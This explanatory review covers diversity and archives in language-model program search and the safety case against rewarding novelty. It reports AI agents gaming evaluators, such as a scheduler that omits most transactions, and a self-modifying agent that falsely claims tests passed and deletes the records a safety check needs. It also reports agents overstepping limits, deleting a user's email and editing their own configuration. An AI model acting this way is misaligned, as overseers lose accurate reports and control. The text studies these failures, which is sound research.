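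The failure in Pan and colleagues' training is the finding most likely to apply elsewhere, because it came from maximising a measure that bad answers could also satisfy, and that can happen with any kind of candidate. Their remedy, crediting variety only among correct answers, applies less widely because it relies on the model already getting some answers right. Where every candidate fails at first, as in the room with seven lights, it gives no credit to stepping stones.

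## Archives in program search with language models

In program search, a language model writes candidate programs and a computer can run each one immediately, so nobody has to guess which will work. The outcome depends on the evaluator, the code that runs each candidate, checks whether its output is valid and gives it a fitness score.

### How the model and the archive work together

A random change to a program's text usually stops the program from running. A language model can make purposeful changes that keep the program running, such as replacing a slow calculation with a faster one. AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a faster model, Gemini Flash, to explore a wide range of ideas and a more powerful one, Gemini Pro, for deeper suggestions.

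The company has published much less about AlphaEvolve's archive. As *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out, it named MAP-Elites and island models, in which several subpopulations evolve separately, as inspirations but gave no further details. What outsiders know about such archives therefore comes mostly from open-source systems. One of them, *OpenEvolve* (2025), appeared six days after Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve and is an open implementation of it. *GAE* and *ThetaEvolve* describe its loop:

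1. Pick a parent program from the archive.
2. Write a prompt that contains the parent's code and some of the best other programs.
3. Ask the language model for a modified program, either as a list of replacements or as a complete rewrite.
4. Test the new program in stages and give it a score.
5. Put it on its parent's island and apply the usual MAP-Elites rule to that island's grid.

These systems often take the grid's axes from the program's text. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better ways of retrieving documents, uses the length of the code and its edit distance from the rest of the population (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another). Edit distance has the same problem as comparing genomes, because renaming every variable produces a program that is far from the original but does the same thing. Such an archive has the structure of MAP-Elites but no behaviour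 descriptor, so a full grid shows only that the programs' text differs.

ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, promotes variety mainly through its choice of parents. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, give each program on an island the weight

weight = σ(λ × (F − M)) × 1 / (1 + N)

Here F is the program's fitness, M is the island's median fitness and N is the number of offspring the program already has. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at the median, and λ controls how much fitness matters. A program of median fitness with no offspring has a weight of 0.5. A much fitter program with a σ of 0.95 and nine offspring has a weight of 0.095, so it is about a fifth as likely to become the next parent.

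Lange and colleagues call the second factor novelty, but it measures how little the search has used a program, not how unusual the program is. A near-copy of the best program would count as novel until it had offspring of its own. A separate filter checks for near-copies by converting each new program's code into a list of numbers and comparing it with the lists for the other programs on the island. If the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.95, another language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system can reject it without testing it. The filter gives no extra credit for being very different, so a program with a similarity of 0.94 passes just as easily as one with a similarity of 0.1.

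One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result after trying about 150 programs, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands.

### An archive of agents that rewrite themselves

The programs in an archive can also rewrite their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive. That agent analyses the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes one improvement and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new agent on coding tasks. The underlying language model stays the same.

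The archive keeps every agent that still runs and can edit code, however badly it scores. This is a minimal criterion in Lehman and Stanley's sense, but the system has no novelty score or descriptor and does not measure how different two agents are. It chooses parents roughly in proportion to their scores and in inverse proportion to their number of working offspring, and every agent keeps some chance of being chosen.

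After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in open-source Python projects. A separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents' improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and picking the best. The improvements also carried over to another model. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5.

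Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent at first lowered the score. To test whether keeping such agents in the archive mattered, the researchers tried two simpler versions. One kept only the latest working agent and reached 23.0 per cent. The other kept the archive but always chose the highest scorer as the parent, and it reached 39.7 per cent. The full version scored 27 points higher than the one without an archive. Returning to the best agent therefore accounts for about 17 of those points, and letting weaker agents reproduce accounts for the other 10.

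That split is approximate. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot, and they tested agents on at most 200 SWE-bench tasks, so each score has a standard error of about three points or more. The lack of repeats is understandable, since a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000. On a smaller set of Polyglot tasks, the version that always chose the best agent also did worse, scoring 30.0 per cent against 38.0.

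The agents could not change the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by letting its agent rewrite the rules for selection and survival during a run. Only the evaluator and the number of attempts are fixed. For example, if one family of programs is taking up most of the attempts and improving less and less, the agent can direct more attempts to other families. On ten programming-contest tasks, the agent's average score on held-out tests was 20.5 per cent higher than that of EvoX, a system that can revise fewer parts of its own search.

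### What the diversity machinery adds

Developers have tested parts of their own systems by removing or replacing them. In ShinkaEvolve, always modifying the best program gave fast early progress that soon levelled off, while results kept improving with the weighted choice of parents. Rejecting near-copies also helped a lot, but adding a second model's assessment made little difference. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares two kinds of MAP-Elites grid with a plain list of the fittest programs, and reports that the system needed a grid to beat AlphaEvolve's results.

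These comparisons suggest that concentrating on the current best program is a mistake, which agrees with the maze results. They do not show that a more unusual program is more likely to lead to an improvement. *TurboEvolve* (2026) measured how far each new program was from its parent in the archive and found that this distance did not reliably predict an immediate gain in score. The comparisons also do not show that a system needs all of these parts, because each comparison removes only one part from the full system.

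*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) compares two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The simpler one asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. It has no grid or islands, and it does not favour fitter programs as examples.

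Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. Changing the problem mattered more than changing the method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, every method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles includes such advice, and the system reached its published result in three out of three runs with that prompt, but in only one out of three with a bare description of the problem.

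The comparison is limited because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and because their own methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve divided its budget between that model and two cheaper ones. The batch method also preserves some variety by picking its examples at random instead of always showing the best, so the result is evidence against complex search methods more than against variety itself. None of the methods came close to AlphaEvolve on the 11-dimensional kissing problem, where the goal is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve found 593, the two simple methods 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, but programs for this problem also have to build on earlier constructions.

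Gideoni and colleagues also compared the methods on designing a fixed sequence of model calls for solving competition mathematics. The original selection used three noisy evaluations of each design. When they tested the winners ten times, the scores dropped and ShinkaEvolve was no better than independent sampling. The winners had been lucky, like the elites that MAP-Elites keeps when it tests a walking robot only once. On new problems, every automated method did worse than a simple majority vote among several answers.

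Oved, Pony and colleagues (October 2026) raised a different objection to earlier comparisons in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. Researchers usually give each method the same number of candidate programs, but an evolutionary prompt contains the parent and part of the archive, so it is much longer than a prompt that only describes the task. The study measured how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each method used. One evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000.

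Oved and colleagues analysed 600 runs of 200 iterations each, 40 for every combination of five tasks and three search strategies. The strategies were OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, which adapts its settings as it goes. All the runs used the small model GPT-5-mini. Given the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5 per cent or less on 12 of the 15 combinations. It won by 23 to 28 per cent on the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. A rerun with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks gave a similar split.

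The switch to tokens explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. With equal numbers of candidates and invalid programs removed, evolution's average lead over sampling was only 9 per cent. Counting tokens cut it to 7 per cent. The choice of model made a larger difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on three tasks in computer systems, evolution's average lead was 30 per cent, and on one of them, planning data transfers, it was between 53 and 59 per cent. The method also favoured sampling somewhat, because the budgets ran out when sampling had levelled off but evolution was still improving.

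This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because independent sampling lacks an archive, selection by fitness, and any chance to correct an earlier program. If it does nearly as well as evolution on a task, none of the three can be adding much there. But any of them could be the reason evolution does better on other tasks, such as the Heilbronn problem.

The clearest evidence for diversity comes from mixing language models. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) used Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Their grid records behaviour, including how much of the computer's memory a program touches. They compared one model, four copies of the same model, and four different models from the GPT and Claude families. The groups of four shared their best programs after each round, and every set-up made about the same total number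 of model calls.

| Set-up | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four copies of one model covered slightly less of the grid than one model alone, so the extra coverage came from mixing models, not from running four searches in parallel. The mixed group also did better against human-written programs that had not been used in the search. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the best program beat or tied with 70 per cent of them when the model worked in the mixed group, 54 per cent when it worked with copies of itself and 65 per cent alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

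The QD-scores are less reliable than the coverage figures. Fitness in Core War depends on the opponents, and each set-up produced some of its own opponents, so the scores may not be fully comparable. The caption to one graph also lists the copies of one model as having the highest final QD-score, which contradicts the totals in the table. Donaghy and Rastogi tested only this game. Their result supports drawing candidates from more varied sources, which is different from rewarding a candidate for being unusual.

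### A scheduler that left out 99 transactions in 100

A search that tries many programs also tests its evaluator many times. An evaluator exploit is a solution that scores well through a fault in the evaluator without doing the task. A striking case comes from *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, September 2026), by the team that later made the comparison by tokens. To find out how best to divide a budget between more runs and more iterations per run, the team ran the same three strategies 40 times each, for 200 iterations per run.

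One task was to schedule database transactions so that the whole set finishes as early as possible. The evaluator used three workloads of 100 transactions each and calculated

score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

where the makespan is the time the schedule takes to finish. Before awarding a score, it checked that the schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained. It never checked that all 100 were there.

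| Strategy | Average score of a single run | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions scheduled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. Its makespan was 46, compared with 227 for EvoX's best program, and its score was more than four times any earlier result. OpenEvolve's best program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third. EvoX's best program, which ranked last, was the only one that scheduled every transaction.

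OpenEvolve's exploit is arguably more worrying. Anybody who saw a score of 21,277 would suspect a mistake, but 4,973 looks like a respectable 13 per cent improvement on 4,386. A team that ran only OpenEvolve and looked only at the score could easily have adopted a scheduler that loses transactions.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced the extreme exploit, so a sample of one random run would have had a 5 per cent chance of including it, and a sample of three about 15 per cent. The exploit also inflated AdaEvolve's average. If both runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would move AdaEvolve from first to last on average single-run score.

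Oved and colleagues left the exploits in their results so that the results would be comparable with earlier work, and they argue that finding exploits is a benefit of using many runs. That is fair, since the flaw was already in the evaluator and a smaller study would probably have missed it. But the researchers found the flaw only because they examined what the winning programs did.

This study varied the number of runs and iterations, not a reward for novelty. The three strategies differ in many ways, and the study did not compare more and less diverse versions of any one of them. It therefore shows what can happen when a wide search uses a weak evaluator, but it does not isolate the effect of rewarding novelty.

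### Exploits in other program searches

For the comparison by tokens, Oved and colleagues ran the winning programs again and checked whether they had done the whole task. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program had scored 5.06 times as much as the best independent sample, but the ratio fell to 1.02 with the exploits removed. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all exploited the same faulty check, and more than a third of all candidates had scores at that level.

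Two of the other four tasks had similar faults. The evaluator for planning data transfers relied on prices supplied by the program it was scoring. Of the 113 winning programs the researchers could rerun, 2 misstated these prices and 2 others sent no data. In 22 of 120 runs on a task that allocates computing resources to language models, the top-scoring program answered only 2 per cent of requests, although an extra check kept these programs out of the results. The evaluators for packing circles and for the Heilbronn problem check the finished arrangement, and the audit found no exploits there. It also found none on transaction scheduling when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs, so the choice of model also affects which faults a search finds.

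An agent that modifies its own code can also disable the check meant to measure it. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a goal other than coding ability. In very long sessions, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, when it had not run any. The researchers scored each agent on how well it prevented such false reports, with a maximum score of 2.

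One agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it had removed the records that the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. As a result, the check could no longer detect false reports, and the underlying problem remained. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that exploits were more frequent when they left it visible. They could trace the removal because the archive preserved each agent's ancestry and every change to its code.

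In this case the search used a safety check as its score, so the score rose as the check stopped working. The archive accepted the agent because it could still edit code, and its high score then made it a likely parent, so the search was rewarding the score rather than novelty. A search that always modified the best scorer would have favoured this agent even more.

### Separating diversity from weak evaluation

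No 2026 experiment seems to have measured whether rewarding difference makes evaluator exploits more common. The closest is *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which used OpenEvolve to search for rules for what a language model can delete from its working memory of a long text. Four runs of 500 iterations used different diversity settings, including the number of islands, the population size and the randomness of the model's suggestions.

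In two of these runs, the best program scored 95.6 by deleting nothing. The evaluator used during the search did not check how much memory was left, so doing no work looked like a perfect result. After the researchers fixed this, the best scores in those two runs were 68.2 and 27.0. The extra diversity did not bring the hoped-for benefit either, as none of the four runs moved from its starting family of rules to the structurally different one the researchers were aiming for.

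The experiment changed several settings at once and ran each combination only once, so it cannot show whether diversity made the exploit more likely. A proper test would use one evaluator with a known fault and give every version of the search the same budget. The versions would differ only in how strongly they rewarded diversity, and each would need enough runs to count a rare event. If about 1 run in 20 finds the exploit, as with AdaEvolve, 40 runs per version would produce only about two cases, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of that rate.

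Such a test would also have to measure how often exploits appear separately from how far they spread, because diversity could affect the two differently. Trying more unusual programs gives a search more chances to find a fault to exploit. Once a program has found one, a search that always chooses the best scorer makes that program the parent of everything that follows. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. In its system, a second agent reviews candidates and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

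ShinkaEvolve's formula for choosing parents would slow this spread at first. Because σ cannot exceed 1, a program that uses an exploit has at most twice the weight of an unused program of median fitness, and producing one offspring removes that advantage. But each offspring that inherits the exploit starts with a high score and no offspring of its own. Once more than half the programs on an island use the exploit, the median is an inflated score. Unless λ is very small, the weights of the programs without the exploit then fall close to zero.

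An OpenEvolve grid also gives only partial protection. An exploit starts in a single cell, but a version with longer or shorter code can land in another cell and replace the legitimate program there because it scores higher. OpenEvolve also puts top-scoring programs into its prompts as examples, so the language model can copy the exploit even when the parent program is legitimate.

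## The argument that rewarding difference rewards poorly understood behaviour

The program-search experiments leave open whether a reward for difference leads a search to more faults in its evaluator. A broader argument holds that such a reward is risky even when the evaluator works properly:

1. Novel behaviour is behaviour far from anything seen before.
2. People have mostly tested and understood behaviour that they have seen before.
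3. A search that selects for novelty therefore selects for behaviour that people understand less well.
4. Behaviour that people understand less well is more likely to do harm, or to do harm that nobody notices.

This argument combines points made mainly in two papers. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why designers have little control over what an undirected search produces. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system built to produce novelty becomes harder to predict, so a safety test may soon stop applying to what it makes. Both papers are about open-ended systems, which keep producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from.

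The claim that poorly understood behaviour is more often harmful is still a conjecture, but other parts of the argument are better supported. A novelty score measures distance from earlier behaviour by definition. In simulation, agents rewarded only for diverse behaviour have crossed known hazards. There is also a proof that a certain kind of agent, one that never stops exploring, will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

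### What the designer controls

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a search can depart from its designer's wishes. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including the unstated wish that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. Agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue for themselves, if they can learn. The table applies these levels to the maze experiments and to biological evolution, which the paper treats as if its purpose were to produce beneficial intelligence.

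| | Fitness search in the maze | Novelty search in the maze | Biological evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | reach the goal undamaged | reach the goal undamaged | beneficial intelligence |
| Explicit incentive | stop near the goal | stop somewhere new | survive and reproduce |
| Agent incentive | none | none | hunger, sexual desire and so on |

The explicit incentive in a fitness-driven search is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective, while in an open-ended search it is a guess about what kind of pressure will eventually produce something the designer wants. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not choose the products. They expect this indirect control to be harder to use safely.

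The maze example only partly supports this point. Rewarding a robot for stopping somewhere new ignores damage, but so does rewarding it for stopping near the goal. The fitness function would keep the robot out of a hole only if the hole were far from the goal.

A further gap can arise between what a search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and people ended up with desires that used to serve those ends, such as hunger. In rich countries, more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. The maze robots have no incentives of their own because they do not learn during a trial, so this gap matters only when a search produces agents that do learn. Ecoffet and colleagues don't think every such gap is bad. They think that most of what people value, including love and justice, exists because humans came to pursue more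 than reproduction.

Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether people can steer an open-ended process, and they acknowledge that it is inconclusive. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to solve a problem did nothing about it and caused a lot of ecological damage. These examples are also only loosely related to novelty search, because the fox breeders selected for tameness, which is a fixed objective, and nobody selected the toads for being different.

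### Predictability and safety certificates

Sheth and colleagues start from the definition of novelty given by Hughes and colleagues, under which an observer who stops learning will always meet later artifacts that are harder to predict. They restate it in terms of probability. Let P(t, T) be the probability that an observer who has seen the first t artifacts gives to artifact T, and let E stand for the average over chance. Then

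for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[P(t, T′)] < E[P(t, T)]

There is always something further ahead that the observer considers less likely. Sheth and colleagues conclude that unpredictability is part of what open-endedness means, so better engineering could not remove it.

The restatement is not quite valid because it assumes that a higher prediction error means a lower probability. This is true of a single outcome but not always of averages. Suppose the observer always gives artifact 20 a probability of 0.3, and gives artifact 40 a probability of either 0.9 or 0.01, with equal chance. If error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, the expected error rises from 1.2 to 2.4 from artifact 20 to artifact 40, but the average probability also rises, from 0.3 to about 0.46. This weakens the argument only slightly, because expected error is itself a reasonable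 measure of unpredictability.

A more important limit is that the formula describes an observer who stops learning at time t. An open-ended system must also be learnable, so an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting each later artifact. The formula is therefore a good argument against testing a system once and trusting it indefinitely, but a much weaker one against a system that people keep studying.

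Sheth and colleagues define safety in a similar way. Let h(T) be the harm that artifact T does, which is never below zero. The estimated risk is

R(t, T) = E[h(T), given what the observer knows after t artifacts]

An artifact is acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than a threshold ε. The safety certificate lapses if

there are times t < T < T′ such that R(t, T) ≤ ε and R(t, T′) > ε

For example, with a threshold of 0.01, an observer who has seen 10 artifacts might put the risk from artifact 11 at 0.002 and the risk from artifact 50 at 0.03. Approving artifact 11 then gives no reason to approve artifact 50. The paper treats alignment with human values the same way, replacing estimated harm with a measure of how badly an artifact fits those values.

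This condition describes something that can happen but doesn't have to. A system that kept inventing new chess openings could be novel forever without doing any harm, so its certificate would never lapse. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment version does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, and the same is true of the harm version. Both risks in the condition are estimates made at time t, so the observer already expects artifact 50 to be dangerous. The condition therefore leaves out the most worrying case, in which the observer wrongly estimates the risk of artifact 50 to be 0.002 as well.

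There is some evidence that systems can become less safe as they change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents which modify their own models, memory, tools or workflows can lose their safety training, even when they are built on leading language models. Sheth and colleagues describe a case in which OpenClaw, a software agent that acts on a user's behalf, filled its working memory, and the mechanism that condenses old material dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The agent then began deleting the user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

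These cases support the claim that a certificate can lapse, but not that rewarding novelty causes the lapse. According to Sheth and colleagues, the agent that deleted the email was still pursuing its assigned task. It had lost an instruction, which can happen just as easily to an agent with a fixed objective.

### Ten unsafe cells in ten thousand

Suppose a quality-diversity algorithm fills an archive of 10,000 cells, and one in every 1,000 of the elites is unsafe. The archive then holds 10 unsafe elites, however hard they were to find. Suppose also that a random genome has a one-in-a-million chance of behaving in one of these 10 ways. Someone who tried 10,000 random genomes would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding even one. The archive contains all 10 because the algorithm is designed to collect behaviour that random sampling would miss.

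Whether this matters depends on how people use the archive. Someone who picks one elite at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting an unsafe one. A robot that made 1,000 random choices from the archive would have a 63 per cent chance of using an unsafe elite at least once. Checking a small sample would not help much, because a tester would have to examine about 2,600 elites to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the 10 unsafe ones.

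The direction of the effect depends on whether unsafe behaviour is rare among random genomes, and often it is common. Suppose half of all random controllers make a walking robot fall over, but falls occupy only 100 of the archive's 10,000 cells. A random sample of 10,000 controllers would contain about 5,000 that fall, while the full archive would contain 100. Spreading a search evenly over behaviour increases the share of rare behaviours and reduces the share of common ones, whether they are safe or not.

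Part of the effect also comes from the size of the collection. If a fitness-driven search produced 10,000 solutions and one in 1,000 was unsafe, that collection would contain 10 unsafe solutions too. Showing that rewarding difference is the cause would require evidence that it raises the rate of unsafe solutions, which the arithmetic cannot provide because it assumes a rate.

### New to the program and new to people

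The argument that novel behaviour is poorly understood conflates what the program has stored with what people have studied. A novelty score depends on the program's stored behaviours, so a new run on an old problem may rediscover a lot of behaviour that engineers know well.

A low novelty score doesn't guarantee that anyone understands a solution either, because a descriptor leaves out most of what the solution does. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes a fitness-driven search in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because those parts had a subtle electromagnetic effect on the rest. It also worked only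 at the temperatures found in his laboratory. A descriptor based on output would have recorded nothing unusual, because the output was exactly what Thompson had asked for, yet how the circuit worked was very hard to understand.

Once a search has covered the ordinary ways of moving, behaviour that is new to the search is more likely to be unfamiliar to engineers too. The argument is therefore more convincing for a long search in a large behaviour space than early in any search.

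People can also come to understand novel behaviour well, and learn from it, if they have time to study it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level. It made moves that human professionals rarely would. People studied its play and improved their results against it, while the program kept finding new ways to win.

A search can produce designs faster than people can study them. Suppose it produces 1,000 new designs a day and a team can study 50. After 30 days, 28,500 designs will be unexamined. The team may still understand most of them if many are variations on a few ideas, but not if every design works in its own way. Hughes and colleagues note that a system is no longer open-ended for human observers once its products become too complex for people to learn from. But this only changes what the system is called,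 and it could keep running.

### Strange behaviour and harmful behaviour

One of the best-known surprises from MAP-Elites was harmless. Antoine Cully and colleagues used the algorithm to collect gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could find another way to walk after being damaged. The descriptor recorded how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that no gait could fill the cell where all six feet stayed off the ground, but the search found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

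In the other case, researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the arm's gripper so it could not open or close, expecting the arm to do little more than push the box. The search found a movement that hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open, and the arm then held the box firmly and carried it around. Whether this movement is harmful depends on why the gripper was disabled, not on how strange the movement is. Here it helped the arm move the box, but it would have defeated a safety measure if the researchers had disabled the gripper to stop the arm from picking things up.

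*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) measured harm directly in a simulation of skill discovery, in which an agent learns many different behaviours without being given a task. One method, LSD, gives each skill its own direction in a learned space and rewards the agent for moving as far as possible in that direction. Like novelty search, LSD rewards difference without regard to usefulness. The agent moved around a circular room with four hazardous areas, and entering one added to a safety cost.

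The LSD skills covered the whole room, including the hazards. Hussonnois and colleagues compared them with those from their own method, HaSD, which adds a second reward learned from judgements about which of two movements is better. In most of the experiments, including this one, a program supplied the judgements. A second learning program then used each set of skills to reach random goals, without being told where the hazards were. The table also includes DIAYN, an older method that rewards skills for being easy to tell apart.

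| Method | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD cut the cost by 44 per cent compared with LSD and reached almost as many goals. This is good evidence that rewarding diversity alone makes an agent indifferent to hazards, and that it can keep most of its usefulness when something else steers it away from them. The results don't show that more diversity means more harm. DIAYN covered less of the room than LSD, but its cost was twice as high. On three of the five robots in a harder environment, LSD failed to learn useful movements and incurred little cost because the robots hardly went anywhere.

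The experiment also does not test whether poorly understood behaviour is more dangerous, because the researchers placed the hazards themselves and knew exactly what was wrong with entering them. An earlier paper, *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023), warns that an unconstrained cooking robot might discover ways of harming people with a kitchen knife. That case is imagined, and an engineer would understand the danger there too. In both examples, the reward leaves out something people care about.

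Sheth and colleagues go further and propose an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must make the third worse. They don't derive this claim, and "must" seems too strong. A search that spends half its trials on repeated falls could avoid them and become both faster and safer without losing novelty. But the simulated agents did face such a trade-off. When Hussonnois and colleagues gave more weight to the judgements about good movements, the skills became safer but covered less of the room.

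Novelty search has done little damage since 2008, but this record is weak evidence that it is safe, as Lehman (2019) explains in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*. Most experiments in evolutionary robotics take place in simple simulated worlds that contain only what the task needs. A robot in an empty maze can't break a vase or injure anyone. When researchers use real robots, they supervise them closely and arrange the surroundings to prevent accidents. If a robot is damaged anyway, they are unlikely to publish that.

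### Surprises under a fixed objective

One objection is that searches with a fixed objective also produce behaviour that nobody expected. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories of this kind from 90 submitted by researchers who study digital evolution. They think the most common surprise is probably that a fitness function rewards something other than what its designer intended.

Several of these stories involve a score that the search raised without doing the task:

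- In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, with average speed over ten seconds as their fitness. Many grew tall and rigid and simply fell over, which gave them a high speed. Some added a somersault.
- GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software, had to fix a program that sorted numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which had nothing out of order, much as the transaction scheduler later scored well by leaving out almost all its transactions.
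- In another GenProg experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the right answers. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the test gave a perfect score to that candidate and to others as well.
- In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The search found that a large enough force exceeded the biggest number the simulator could store, so the simulator recorded it as zero. The crushing force therefore earned a perfect score for gentleness.

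None of these searches needed a reward for novelty to find behaviour that its designers had not foreseen, so poorly understood behaviour is not unique to methods that reward difference. In a real system, deleting files or applying an enormous braking force would also be far more dangerous than walking on elbows.

The stories that Lehman and colleagues collected do not show which kind of search produces more surprising behaviour. They asked specifically for surprising stories, so the collection gives no rate of surprise per run. Most researchers also use fixed objectives, so most of the surprises would come from fixed objectives even if novelty search were more prone to them. In his 2019 paper, Lehman calls it an open question whether divergent search raises different safety concerns from search with an explicit objective.

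One story also weakens a common remedy, testing candidates before letting them reproduce. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. After Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to do the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. The pressure to reproduce was enough to defeat the test, again without any reward for being different.

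Sheth and colleagues reply that a fixed objective at least helps with prediction, because observers can expect a system that maximises a known reward to prefer behaviour that earns a high reward. In their view, an open-ended system has no stable objective to guide predictions, and a reward for novelty pushes its behaviour away from what observers have already seen.

AlphaGo is a good test of this reply. Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues, whose first example is AlphaGo. Yet AlphaGo has a fixed objective, which is to win. Observers who knew this could predict that it would beat them, but not which moves it would make. Similarly, a high score was predictable for Feldt's braking software, but nobody predicted how the search would get it.

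Observers can also make some predictions about a diverse search, but about little beyond what the program measures. Novelty search should eventually spread out over the behaviours it can reach, and an elite's cell in MAP-Elites gives its approximate descriptor. The team with the six-legged robot knew that any gait filling the last cell would keep the robot's feet off the ground, but they did not know that the robot would walk on its elbows.

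The reply is more convincing as a point about attention. A fitness-driven search usually ends with one best solution, and its designers know that any exploit is likely to rank near the top. They can spend a 40-hour working week examining that solution. With 10,000 elites to examine in the same time, they would have about 14 seconds for each. Even if the two kinds of search produced equally strange behaviour, more of it would go unexamined in the larger collection.

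### Agents that explore without limit

There is one general proof that exploration can be fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study an agent that repeatedly acts, receives an observation and earns a reward between 0 and 1, in a world that never restarts. Its value, V, is the average future reward it can expect, with greater weight on rewards that come sooner. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

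V* − V → 0 with probability 1, in every computable environment

Here V* is the value of acting as well as possible from the same point, and a computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The condition is weaker than it looks, because an agent that has fallen into a pit satisfies it by doing as well as possible from inside the pit.

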